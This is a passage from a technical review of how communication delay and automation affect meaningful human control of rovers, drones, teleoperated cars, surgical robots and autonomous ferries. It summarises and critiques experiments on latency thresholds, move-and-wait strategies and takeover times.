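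At these speeds the rover covered an average of three to four metres during each round trip of the signal, about half as far as the car at 50 km/h covers in half a second. The operators drove slowly and corrected gently, which are the two remedies for phase lag, and some used cruise control to hold a low speed. The comparison between delays is rough because the second group had three hours of training for each delay, while the first had about fifteen minutes, and the second group also had a display that helped to predict the rover's path. Even with an eight-second delay, a rover at the average speed could cover NASA's minimum of six kilometres a day in under three and a half hours.

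Driving this way is impossible on Mars. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026) puts the one-way delay at roughly 3 to 22 minutes and notes that most new observations cannot influence a rover until the next planning cycle. Planners instead study pictures and terrain data, mark a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole plan, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, which operates the rover. They also set limits in advance. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) lists zones the rover must not enter and limits on wheel slip, time and motor current.

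The rover then steers around obstacles by itself. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Perseverance used its onboard navigation for about 90 per cent of 32.1 kilometres of driving. Nobody on Earth can intervene during such a drive, but the planners still have a strong claim to meaningful control. They have relevant information and hours to weigh it, they understand the rover's abilities, and their instructions determine where it goes and when it must stop. Early in the mission, they chose a longer route around a rugged area called Séítah, over ground they expected the navigation software to handle faster.

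Planners can keep this control even when software drafts the plan. In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write the waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and reviewed the route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they adjusted the route where ground-level pictures the model had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. This independent evidence made their approval a real check on the plan.

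The whole argument depends on the rover's surroundings changing slowly. Rocks and ridges will be in the same place tomorrow, so a picture that is hours old can still support a good decision, and a rover that stops at one of its limits is usually safe until the next plan arrives. This assumption fails during a Mars landing. Perseverance's descent in 2021 took about seven minutes, and NASA put the one-way signal time at more than eleven. By the time people on Earth learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes. Engineers could control the landing only beforehand, by designing and testing the system.

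Even when the rover's surroundings aren't changing, long deliberation doesn't help if the pictures don't show the danger. In 2009, for example, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

City streets fail the assumption in most cases, although a car stopped at night beside a closed lane may come close to meeting it.

### Sharing authority with a delayed pilot

Some machines can't stop while they wait for a person's instruction, so designers have to decide how long the machine should wait and what it should do if the instruction comes late. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) worked this out in detail for a drone that may be on a collision course with another aircraft. The drone has a detect-and-avoid system, which can spot the other aircraft and steer clear of it, and a remote pilot, whose link has a round-trip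 latency of 0.2 to 10 seconds.

Before the flight, a computer prepares a *wait map*. For each combination of distance, height difference, speed and heading, it estimates how long the drone can wait before the two aircraft come too close. The estimate accounts for how the other aircraft might turn, climb or change speed. Most waits are between 5 and 10 seconds, and they are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on.

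In flight, separate software called an allocation agent decides who has authority:

- If no command has arrived, the drone stays on course as long as the map allows at least four seconds of waiting and the agent predicts no loss of safe separation. Otherwise the onboard system takes over.
- If a command arrives and is still safe, the drone carries it out.
- If a command arrives too late to be safe, the agent looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose. If it finds none, it looks for one in the same plane, horizontal or vertical, and after that it accepts any safe manoeuvre.

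Tabassum and Bai simulated 10,000 encounters. With varying latency, the agent reduced the number of times authority passed to the onboard system from 87,153 to 10,278, and the drone received 16 per cent more pilot commands. No encounter led to a near mid-air collision. When the agent had to replace a pilot's command, it matched the pilot's plane of manoeuvre and direction 84 per cent of the time on average. In the other 16 per cent it matched only the plane of manoeuvre, so the drone could turn right when the pilot had chosen left.

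Waiting slightly increased the risk. Tabassum and Bai's measure of how much of the flight the drone spent too close to the other aircraft rose by about a fifth, although the incidents were brief. They classify the risk as "remote" in both cases, but they calculate it by dividing a share of the flight path by the total hours simulated, so running more encounters would make the risk look smaller without making any flight safer. The comparison between the two designs is still valid, but the "remote" label is not very informative.

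Unlike the drone, whose onboard system always has some manoeuvre to fall back on, a car that has called for help may have none. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a car that reaches a construction site its software was not designed to handle, so a remote operator guides it through. If the link then degrades, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software is still outside the conditions it was designed for. Even braking in a straight line could be unsafe with another vehicle close behind, as some of the same researchers had found in earlier simulations.

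Because nobody can guarantee a reliable link, Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a system built for that purpose. This would rule out some of the situations where companies most want remote help. It would also make it safer to give the remote person authority, because the car would still have a controller if the link failed.

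### What the models assume about people

Most of these models replace the person with a number or a formula. Khalil and Kwon used an automatic controller, and Xie and colleagues' operator holds back whenever the calculated chance of a collision passes 30 per cent. Tabassum and Bai's pilot is a program that is based on experiments with real pilots and chooses its manoeuvres with a published algorithm. The simulations therefore can't show whether a human pilot would notice something the onboard system had missed, and that possibility is the main reason for waiting.

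A single figure for response time also hides the slow responses. Suppose an operator answers in 4 seconds nine times out of ten and in 20 seconds the tenth time, perhaps because the scene is confusing. The average of 5.6 seconds is within a 6-second budget, but the operator misses the deadline one time in ten. The slow cases are likely to be the hard ones, where the operator's judgement matters most. Designers need the full range of measured takeover times, including those of operators who were busy with something else.

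The terms of the inequality also affect one another. A long queue pushes people to decide faster, and a tired operator takes longer to orient. Operators who learn that the machine will act without them may stop hurrying to answer or stop looking closely. The Moon studies used real people, but with no time limit and in sessions too short for using the controls to cause fatigue.

Models also tend to count commands without measuring the thought behind them. In Tabassum and Bai's results, a pilot counts as involved if a command reached the drone and influenced its path, so one who approved every software-suggested manoeuvre without thinking would score as well as one who considered each.

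## Experiments on steering and handling with delay

People change their tactics when a machine responds late. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people as they picked up a small block with a simple remote gripper. The operators could see the gripper, but it responded to their hands up to 3.2 seconds late. Under certain conditions, Sheridan and Ferrell could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long the task would take with one.

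### Move and wait

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explained why such predictions work. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, making one movement and waiting to see the result before making the next. The total time is therefore roughly the time without delay plus one round-trip delay for each wait. A task that takes 6 seconds without delay and needs eight waits would take about 34 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

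Ferrell's gripper could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, extended the work to a mechanical arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three students practised for four and a half hours, then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Black ran the videotape from one recorder through a second to delay their television picture by 3.5 seconds.

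All three students chose move-and-wait, although nobody had suggested it, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without delay. Delay did the most harm to the final positioning. Without delay, the students wobbled the peg back and forth to judge depth on the flat screen, but a 3.5-second delay made that impossible. They also struggled to hold the control still during each wait, because even breathing moved it.

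Move-and-wait slows the task but preserves the operator's control, as long as the scene stays still during each wait, as blocks and pegs do. Ferrell's rule implies that halving the number of waits saves as much time as halving the delay. Under supervisory control, if the machine can put the peg in the hole by itself, the operator waits once instead of eight times.

### Pointing with a late cursor

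When the delay is a fraction of a second, people tend to keep moving. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (MacKenzie and Ware, 1993), eight people clicked on targets with a mouse while the cursor followed their hand slightly late. This lag is equivalent to a round-trip delay because it separates a movement from the sight of its effect.

| Lag | Average time to click | Missed targets |
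|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 0.91 s | 3.6% |
| 25 ms | 0.93 s | 3.6% |
| 75 ms | 1.06 s | 4.9% |
| 225 ms | 1.49 s | 11.3% |

The longest lag cost far more time than its own length, and harder targets suffered more. MacKenzie and Ware fitted this formula to the results, with times in milliseconds:

time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty

A target's difficulty is log₂(distance to target ÷ target width + 1). A target 15 widths away has a difficulty of 4, so the formula gives 0.9 seconds without lag and 1.8 seconds with a lag of 225 milliseconds. The added time is about four times the lag. One explanation is that people home in on a target through a series of smaller movements and the lag delays each one, much as each wait added a delay in Ferrell's experiments. MacKenzie and Ware's participants didn't stop to wait, however, and their errors tripled. Waiting would have prevented the errors but taken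 even longer.

The effect of delay also depends on the task. Pavlovych and Gutwin found that accuracy in hitting targets fell quickly once latency passed 50 milliseconds, while errors in following a moving target began to grow only at around 110 milliseconds. Ware and Balakrishnan found in *Reaching for objects in VR displays* that lag in tracking the hand was critical, but lag in tracking the head mattered relatively little.

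### The 300-millisecond limit

Engineers often cite 300 milliseconds of delay as the limit for remote driving. One source of the figure is a simulator study of 28 people that Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019, which also appears in Neumeier's thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023). Participants drove a long road, a winding course and a course between pylons, and also had to park. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), adding 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. Adding 300 milliseconds clearly did, especially between the pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow manoeuvres.

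The longest fixed delay the study tested was 300 milliseconds, and it tested nothing between 150 and 300. The results show that difficult manoeuvres begin to suffer somewhere in that range, but they cannot establish 300 milliseconds as a limit or show how much delay is tolerable in a slow manoeuvre.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own experiment shows another problem with the figure. In a driving simulator, 25 people dealt with hazards such as a rolling box, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. Four drives combined 100 or 300 milliseconds of added network delay with video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. A fifth had no added delay and much better video. But the researchers measured a round-trip delay of 413 milliseconds in the simulator itself, so even the fifth drive was past the supposed limit. The longest total delay was about 700 milliseconds.

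People could still drive with delay and poor video, though each increased their workload and modestly affected their driving. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better of the two degraded videos, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. The researchers could not establish the same for the poorer video.

Unchanged speed is not necessarily a good sign, because with a longer delay the car travels farther before any correction takes effect. At 30 km/h, it travels 3.4 metres in 413 milliseconds and 5.9 metres in 713. The drivers in NASA's lunar simulator, by contrast, slowed down.

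Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, tested the same range of delays in smaller steps. Ten volunteers steered a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, while the researchers delayed its response by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100 and recorded the volunteers' brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. The first statistically significant change between neighbouring delays came between 200 and 300 milliseconds, for both speed and accuracy.

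The EEG changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that other studies associate with a heavier mental workload. Operators may therefore be working harder to compensate for a delay before it measurably affects their driving. If so, a test that measures only driving would not detect this extra effort, which could matter later in a shift.

Chen and colleagues' data do not support their suggested maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy had already worsened significantly at 300 milliseconds. They chose 400 because they found no significant change between 400 and 500, but ten people are too few to establish that nothing changed. Their confidence interval for the loss of speed between 400 and 500 extends to 0.047, compared with 0.056 for the step from 200 to 300, so speed could have dropped again by nearly as much.

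Reviews of remote-driving research put the limit on delay between 170 and 700 milliseconds. This range is unsurprising, because the experiments differ in speed, task and equipment, and some report only the delay the experimenters added. A limit is useful only if it specifies the manoeuvre, speed and total delay.

### Fixed and varying delay

Jitter makes steering harder in theory, but the evidence from drivers is less clear. In the 2019 study, varying latency did not consistently make driving worse. The thesis's map of the long road shows stretches with different latencies, so the delay seems to have changed between stretches rather than between video frames. Drivers may have had time to adapt, which rapid jitter would not allow.

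Experiments with fixed delays also tend to make remote control look easier than it is over a mobile network, where the delay can change without warning. MacKenzie and Ware gave people two practice attempts whenever the lag changed, and Black's students knew that every delayed trial would have the same 3.5-second delay.

Some controllers can stay stable when the delay varies. Hejrati, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Manipulators*, connected an operator's arm to a large hydraulic machine through a wearable frame that transmits forces in both directions. Their controller tracked movement and force precisely at fixed and varying delays of up to 150 milliseconds. In a separate test with ten people, scores for "embodiment", the feeling that the machine is part of one's own body, were about 50 per cent higher with a virtual-reality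 headset than with a monitor. Embodiment may help operators work fluently, but it can increase without giving them more control over what the machine does.

A program in Neumeier's thesis recommends slower driving as latency rises, taking into account braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the sharpness of curves. This gives the driver more time to do the same task.

### Thresholds for surgery

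For remote surgery, Varga and Haidegger give an end-to-end latency below 200 milliseconds as ideal and below 300 as acceptable. For force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel resistance, they set a limit of 10 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the force signal must make a round trip within that limit, the patient can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, even if the equipment adds no delay.

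The visual thresholds are delays at which surgeons can still do the work, but shorter delays are not necessarily harmless. People using a mouse made three times as many errors with a delay of 225 milliseconds as with one of 8 milliseconds, and surgery requires more precision than using a mouse.

Delay causes lost time if operators can pause and errors if they can't. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote handling for surgery, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials they began to alternate between moving and pausing, as Ferrell's operators had, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a pace to prevent it. If people had been allowed to pause, the error rate could have looked safe even though the operation was very slow. A surgeon can pause while placing a stitch, but not for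 long while a vessel is bleeding.

### What the countermeasures give back

Countermeasures to delay differ in how much of the decision they leave with the operator. A predictive display shows the vehicle where it is expected to be when the next command arrives, instead of where it appears in the delayed picture. NASA's lunar tests cannot show how much such a display helps, because the drivers who had one also had more training.

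Predicting the vehicle's own position requires little more than its speed, its steering and the delay. The operator still judges the scene, so this prediction restores some control. If the display also predicts what a cyclist will do, the operator is judging the software's forecast instead of the cyclist. The operator cannot check that forecast until the delayed picture arrives, and the vehicle may have acted by then. The collision map described earlier had this weakness.

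Shared control divides the work between the operator and the machine. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) tested ways for operators of a miniature vehicle to set the path and the speed separately, and compared them by collisions, completion time and usability. Even if the vehicle can follow the path by itself, a person still decides where it goes.

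Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) add automatic control to the remote driver's commands in order to stabilise the vehicle. Their "act-and-wait" method resembles Ferrell's strategy, except that the software waits instead of the operator. The more often such software overrides small movements, the harder it becomes to tell whether the driver intended the resulting path.

Ding and Eskandarian (2026), in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, tested a more elaborate system on a one-tenth-scale car. Operators drove with a gaming wheel and pedals while watching the car's camera over a 4G connection. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the car, and return signals took about 300. The researchers also tested command delays of 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds.

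The system encodes the signals so that the delayed link cannot add energy to the control loop and make it oscillate. A small neural network on the car estimates the effects of slopes, wind and rough ground and corrects for them.

In outdoor tests with a 500-millisecond command delay and a target speed of 2 metres per second, the car's speed deviated from the target by up to 1.3 metres per second without the system and up to 0.6 with it. In lane changes at 1.2 metres per second, a wheel ended up as much as 15 centimetres over the lane border without the system, while the wheels stayed at least 20 centimetres inside with it. The lane figures are averages of three trials, and the paper does not report the number of drivers.

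The neural network makes the car follow the operator's commands but does not decide where to go. This improves control when a slope would otherwise push the car off course, but the operator still sees a delayed picture. Ding and Eskandarian prove that the car's tracking error, the gap between its motion and the path calculated from the operator's commands, stays within a bound that does not depend on the delay. If the operator steers from an old picture, the car accurately follows out-of-date commands.

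To find out whether an operator still has control, experimenters should make the software wrong on some trials. For example, they could have a simulated cyclist turn where the display predicts that the cyclist will go straight on, and see whether the operator notices in time to stop. Ding and Eskandarian's experiment could not test this because its disturbances were slopes, wind and uneven ground.

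### Is the network still the bottleneck?

Varga and Haidegger argue that engineers have put too much effort into making networks faster. Sophisticated robots, good displays and fast networks exist, yet remote operation is still rare in many fields, a puzzle known as the "teleoperation paradox". They conclude that 5G can meet the latency and bandwidth needs of most applications under favourable conditions, and that the main obstacles are now operators' situation awareness, training and workload, and the design of the controls.

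Their own experiment used the wire-loop task described earlier, with five participants and a round-trip latency below 20 milliseconds. Performance still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback helped experienced operators but gave novices more to process. A nearly perfect link therefore does not make everyone competent, but the experiment cannot establish that human factors matter more than delay, because nobody performed the task with a longer delay.

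Other measurements also suggest that the network is not always the main source of delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a remote-driving system in which 4G added a median of only 36 milliseconds compared with a wired network, out of a total camera-to-screen delay of 150 to 200 milliseconds. Their own simulator had a delay of 413 milliseconds without any added network delay. In the steering-wheel measurements described earlier, most of the delay came from the research car's motor and control software. A faster network would have helped little in these cases, but better training would not have removed the delay either. The choice between improving networks and training people leaves out a third possible bottleneck, the cameras, video processing and actuators.

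The claim about 5G also depends heavily on "favourable conditions". For remote driving, Varga and Haidegger require a one-way latency below 100 milliseconds for video and 20 milliseconds for commands. Ding and Eskandarian's 4G link exceeded both limits. *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2024) points out that commercial 5G networks mainly improve download speeds, whereas a remotely driven car must upload video. Neumeier took measurements over thousands of kilometres of German roads and found that remote driving was possible in principle, but that conditions varied too much for a driver to rely on it everywhere. Varga and Haidegger partly concede this by listing "tail latency", the delay in the slowest few cases, as a main bottleneck for remote driving alongside situation awareness.

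The two kinds of bottleneck are also hard to separate, because delay itself makes the operator's job harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, operators had a heavier mental workload when the delay was longer. An employer who looks only at workload might blame the operator or the screen layout for a problem that began in the link. Varga and Haidegger's advice makes most sense for systems whose whole delay, including its slowest cases, has already been measured and found short enough for the task.

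### What small groups can show

Black had only three participants, but each repeated the tasks many times with and without delay, and a tenfold increase in time is hard to explain by chance. MacKenzie and Ware's eight participants made more than 9,000 scored attempts in total. Small studies like these reliably show that delay makes precise work slower or less accurate, but they are much weaker evidence for an exact threshold or for how much individuals differ.

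These experiments are weakest at measuring the risk of rare accidents. If 25 people each drive once under a particular delay, as in Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' design, and nobody crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 11 per cent per drive, at the 95 per cent confidence level. No company could accept a rate anywhere near that, so a crash-free simulator study is weak evidence that a delay is safe.

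Short sessions can underestimate or overestimate how well professionals handle delay. Volunteers new to a delay may do worse than professionals who have worked with it for months, but better than the same professionals at the end of a long shift, when the extra effort of compensating has worn them out. Chen and colleagues' volunteers had an average age of 23, and Black chose short, simple tasks because people had tired during long ones with delayed feedback in preliminary trials.

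Participants also know that something is about to happen. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues placed their hazards close together to keep drivers focused, which suits an experiment on steering. The drivers already had their hands on the wheel and were watching the road when each hazard appeared. A remote assistant, by contrast, may go an hour without a request and then get one about a car they have never seen.

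## Experiments on regaining awareness and taking over

People who have only been watching a machine tend to cope worse when it fails than people who have been running it themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a series of navigation decisions. People made the decisions by hand in one condition, with advice from an expert system in others, and only watched the system decide in another. When the system failed, people who had been watching took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had perceived about as much but understood less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people receiving answers instead of working them out. People who still made part of the decision lost less awareness.

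Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014. More automation improved routine performance and usually reduced workload, but it worsened awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. A remote station that highlights a worker near the cones would therefore be less risky than one that proposes a path past them. Their analysis combined the experiments by statistical significance, which gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

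*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts for drivers busy with other things, reviews several experiments that show how drivers drift out of the loop. Drivers looked at the centre of the road less when the car drove itself, and their fatigue rose with the level of automation. In a 2009 experiment by Natasha Merat and Hamish Jamson, drivers of a highly automated car responded late to critical events. Merat and Jamson suspected lower awareness, but also thought that some drivers had been waiting for the audible alert, and waiting for alerts is the whole job of many remote assistants.

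### How long a driver takes

Takeover time runs from the car's request until the person acts on the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Its broadest figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who analysed 520 cases in 2019. The study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall mean was 2.72 seconds. Most of this research measures handovers, although the researchers call them takeovers.

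The review also lists results from individual experiments, including these:

| Year | Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| 2016 | Younger, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| 2018 | Younger, reading, no urgent hazard | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| 2018 | Older, reading, no urgent hazard | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
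| 2019 | All ages, watching a video, urgent hazard | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |

Heavy traffic added almost a second to response times in the 2016 experiment, presumably because drivers had more to take in before acting. People watching videos in the 2019 experiment responded faster than the 2016 drivers who had nothing else to do, so differences between experiments can outweigh the effects each was designed to measure. The 2019 alert combined a visual signal with vibration, whereas the 2016 drivers only heard a sound.

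Liang and colleagues also report that takeover times usually have a long right tail, with a minority of drivers needing far more time than the rest. If the older readers' times follow a log-normal curve, a common distribution with such a tail, about one in twelve would need more than seven seconds and one in a hundred more than ten. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten. However, these readers faced no urgent hazard and might have taken over faster if they had.

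Drivers given less time to take over do so sooner but drive worse afterwards, so measured takeover times partly depend on how much time the experimenter allowed. A fast average therefore doesn't prove that a short time budget is enough. Very long budgets also have a drawback, because drivers may treat an early takeover request as a false alarm.

Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers on real roads, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds reported in the research literature. The most likely reason for the difference is that these were test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and expect trouble.

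### A hand on the wheel

Experimenters judge a driver to be back in control either when the driver shows physical readiness, for example by putting a hand on the wheel, or when the driver makes a first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure, and say researchers usually define it as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. They cite two experiments in which the time to physical readiness barely changed between scenarios. If drivers take no longer to reach for the wheel in a complicated scene than in a simple one, they are probably doing it by reflex, before they have understood the scene.

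The stricter measure still can't establish awareness, because a startled driver who brakes hard with a lorry behind can pass it without having looked in the mirror. Pedal and steering inputs show when someone acted, but experimenters need other measures to find out what the person knew.

Drivers also need time after they have regained control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which 57 people took over from a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a crash seven seconds ahead. They did memory tasks of varying difficulty until the takeover request. Takeovers were safest and most comfortable when five to six seconds remained after the driver's first deliberate input. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a time budget of about eight seconds, and more for slower drivers.

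The design weakens this conclusion. Every request came about seven seconds before the crash site, so drivers had five or six seconds to spare only if they took over within two. The quick drivers may have done well because they were alert or skilled, in which case giving slower drivers the same margin might not produce the same result.

Harder memory tasks brought drivers closer to a collision, but the drivers did not say they needed more time. A person can therefore be worse prepared without noticing, so asking operators whether they had enough time won't reveal every case in which they didn't.

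### Taking over from somewhere else

Nearly all these times come from people sitting in a car or a car simulator, so they may understate how long a remote operator needs. A driver in the seat can look up from a book and see the road. According to the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a remote driver first receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation, and only then sends driving commands. These steps take time, and the link adds further delay.

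The operator also lacks the physical cues described earlier. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), which evaluates an interface for giving vehicles commands instead of steering them, adds the slope of the road and the feel of the pedals to those missing cues. The same problems appear outside the laboratory. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed harsh manoeuvres in remote-driving data from Las Vegas, because they are a sign that the safety driver in the car may have to intervene. It names latency and the replacement of physical sensations by visual displays as difficulties for the remote drivers.

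Remote operation can make a slow response less dangerous, though. If a car stops before it sends a help request, the operator has minutes instead of seconds to respond, and an operator at a console may be more alert than a driver absorbed in a film. The in-car figures are a poor guide mainly when the vehicle is still moving and the remote operator has only just connected.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of highly automated inland vessels, whose first results suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

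### Supervising ferries from the shore

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a remote supervisor's ability to step in. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 people supervised simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre on land. Each person dealt with a handover, then a takeover in which they had to detect the critical event themselves.

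The experiment varied five factors:

| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Video gamers or ship navigators | Neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | More boredom, but only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Present or absent | Worse without it |

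Two of the three factors that clearly mattered are how many vessels each person supervises and what the screen offers them, and an employer decides both before the shift begins. The third, the time available, depends on the traffic and on how early the automation detects a problem. The 20-second window is about as long as operators of inland vessels needed just to take over, so working out which of three ferries was in difficulty could use up any time left.

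The results for background and boredom are less certain. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), in an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that gamers had an advantage when the number of vessels and decision support were taken into account, and that longer monitoring affected performance in combination with time pressure. The later paper gives both effects less weight, but both versions report harm from three vessels, short windows and missing decision support.

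The small size of the experiment explains some of this instability. Five factors with two conditions each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, so each combination would have had one person. Each main comparison is then between two groups of 16, which is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation. Only four people would have faced the combination a company would most want to know about, which is three vessels, 20 seconds and no decision support. The experiment also found little effect of monitoring time, but this is weak reassurance because 30 minutes is a small part of a shift.

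The handover and the takeover are hard to compare because everyone did the handover first. By the second scenario, people had practised with the controls and knew that things go wrong. A real supervisor, by contrast, may have to notice a silent failure after weeks without incident. Veitch (2023) published the raw data, including performance and reaction times, so other researchers can check how much the results vary between individuals.

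The business case for remote operation relies on one person looking after many machines, but Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels, with acceptable performance, in realistic conditions. They propose giving the operator more time to take over. When the ferry's software detects something unfamiliar, such as a fire or a flag that warns of divers, an AI model that interprets images chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked for safe water. The ferry carries it out, or holds its position, until the operator takes over with a joystick.

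Christensen and colleagues tested this method on 40 harbour scenes and ran the whole sequence once on the water. Models that answered in under ten seconds did almost as well at scene understanding as slower ones. The operator gets more time to orient but also has more to understand, because the ferry may already be moving away from the hazard on a course the operator did not choose. The tests involved one vessel, so they don't show that the method makes it safe to supervise several.

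### Awareness through a screen

Awareness is harder to measure than takeover time. One common method is to pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants about the scene. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used a version of this method with people who worked on another task while two ground vehicles drove themselves and sometimes requested help. The simulation paused five times in each of two sessions, and participants answered questions on perception, comprehension and projection for each vehicle. Asking about each vehicle separately can reveal that an operator understands one well but has lost track of the other, which a single takeover time would not show.

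People can also learn from fixed questions what they should have noticed. To avoid this, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, used open descriptions instead. They showed ten people eight videos of driving on motorways, rural roads, residential streets and main roads. When each video stopped, the participants described in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. Their answers show what people pick out from video alone, though someone may have seen a parked van and left it out because it seemed unimportant.

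Neither method suits a car in real traffic, because researchers can't pause traffic on a public road. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends eye tracking or observer ratings there, and says that probes on a closed track should include the road's slope and the car's speed, which a driver in the seat would feel. Eye tracking works well at a fixed console, but it records only where the operator looked, so it can't show whether an operator who looked at a cyclist expected the cyclist to turn.

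*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* reports an experiment in which fifteen licensed drivers watched a driving simulator through the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, which limited their view. The automation raised a true alarm in some scenarios and a false one in others, with or without a car approaching in the other lane. The researchers froze the scene to ask questions, had drivers rate their own awareness and measured how they drove. The false alarms are especially useful because, without them, a driver who swerved at every alarm would look quick and competent.

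These experiments don't include delay. For example, *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways to direct automated vehicles through road works, had 23 people handle requests from vehicles, sometimes several at once, but left latency out of its scope. Veitch and colleagues' five factors don't include it either. Experiments that add delay, such as Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' simulator drives, use people who are already driving. Few published studies vary both the delay and the handover, so no one can say with confidence how much longer a person takes to understand a scene that arrives late.

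A delayed link could lengthen the time an operator needs to regain awareness by more than the delay itself. Suppose an operator needs six looks around a stopped vehicle, moving its camera for each one, and the round-trip latency is half a second. By Ferrell's rule, waiting for the picture to catch up adds three seconds. Showing every camera at once would avoid these waits, but would need more bandwidth and give the operator more to search. An experiment could test whether the added time exceeds the delay by interrupting idle operators with a request, delaying the link by different amounts and freezing the scene when they first act.

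Tests with real vehicles are smaller still. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) compares earlier studies, of which two that used full-size vehicles had eight participants each and several others have no reported number. Link loss is also hard to study outside a simulator, but Costa, Bram and colleagues included it in an exercise on an autonomous river ferry, along with a person overboard, a fire and an evacuation (*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, 2026). The exercise involved a remote operator, simulated passengers and professional rescuers. A single exercise like this can expose poor coordination between these groups, but it can't measure takeover times across a range of delays.

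### Sharing the wheel or trading it

Instead of bringing people back into the loop, a system can keep them in it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and a partly automated car. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels the automation's steering and continuously corrects it. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, then stops steering and resumes about a second after the driver lets go.

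The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, sat at a steering wheel in a simulator and wore a virtual-reality headset. They overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, without using the pedals. In each of eight automated drives, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a collision.

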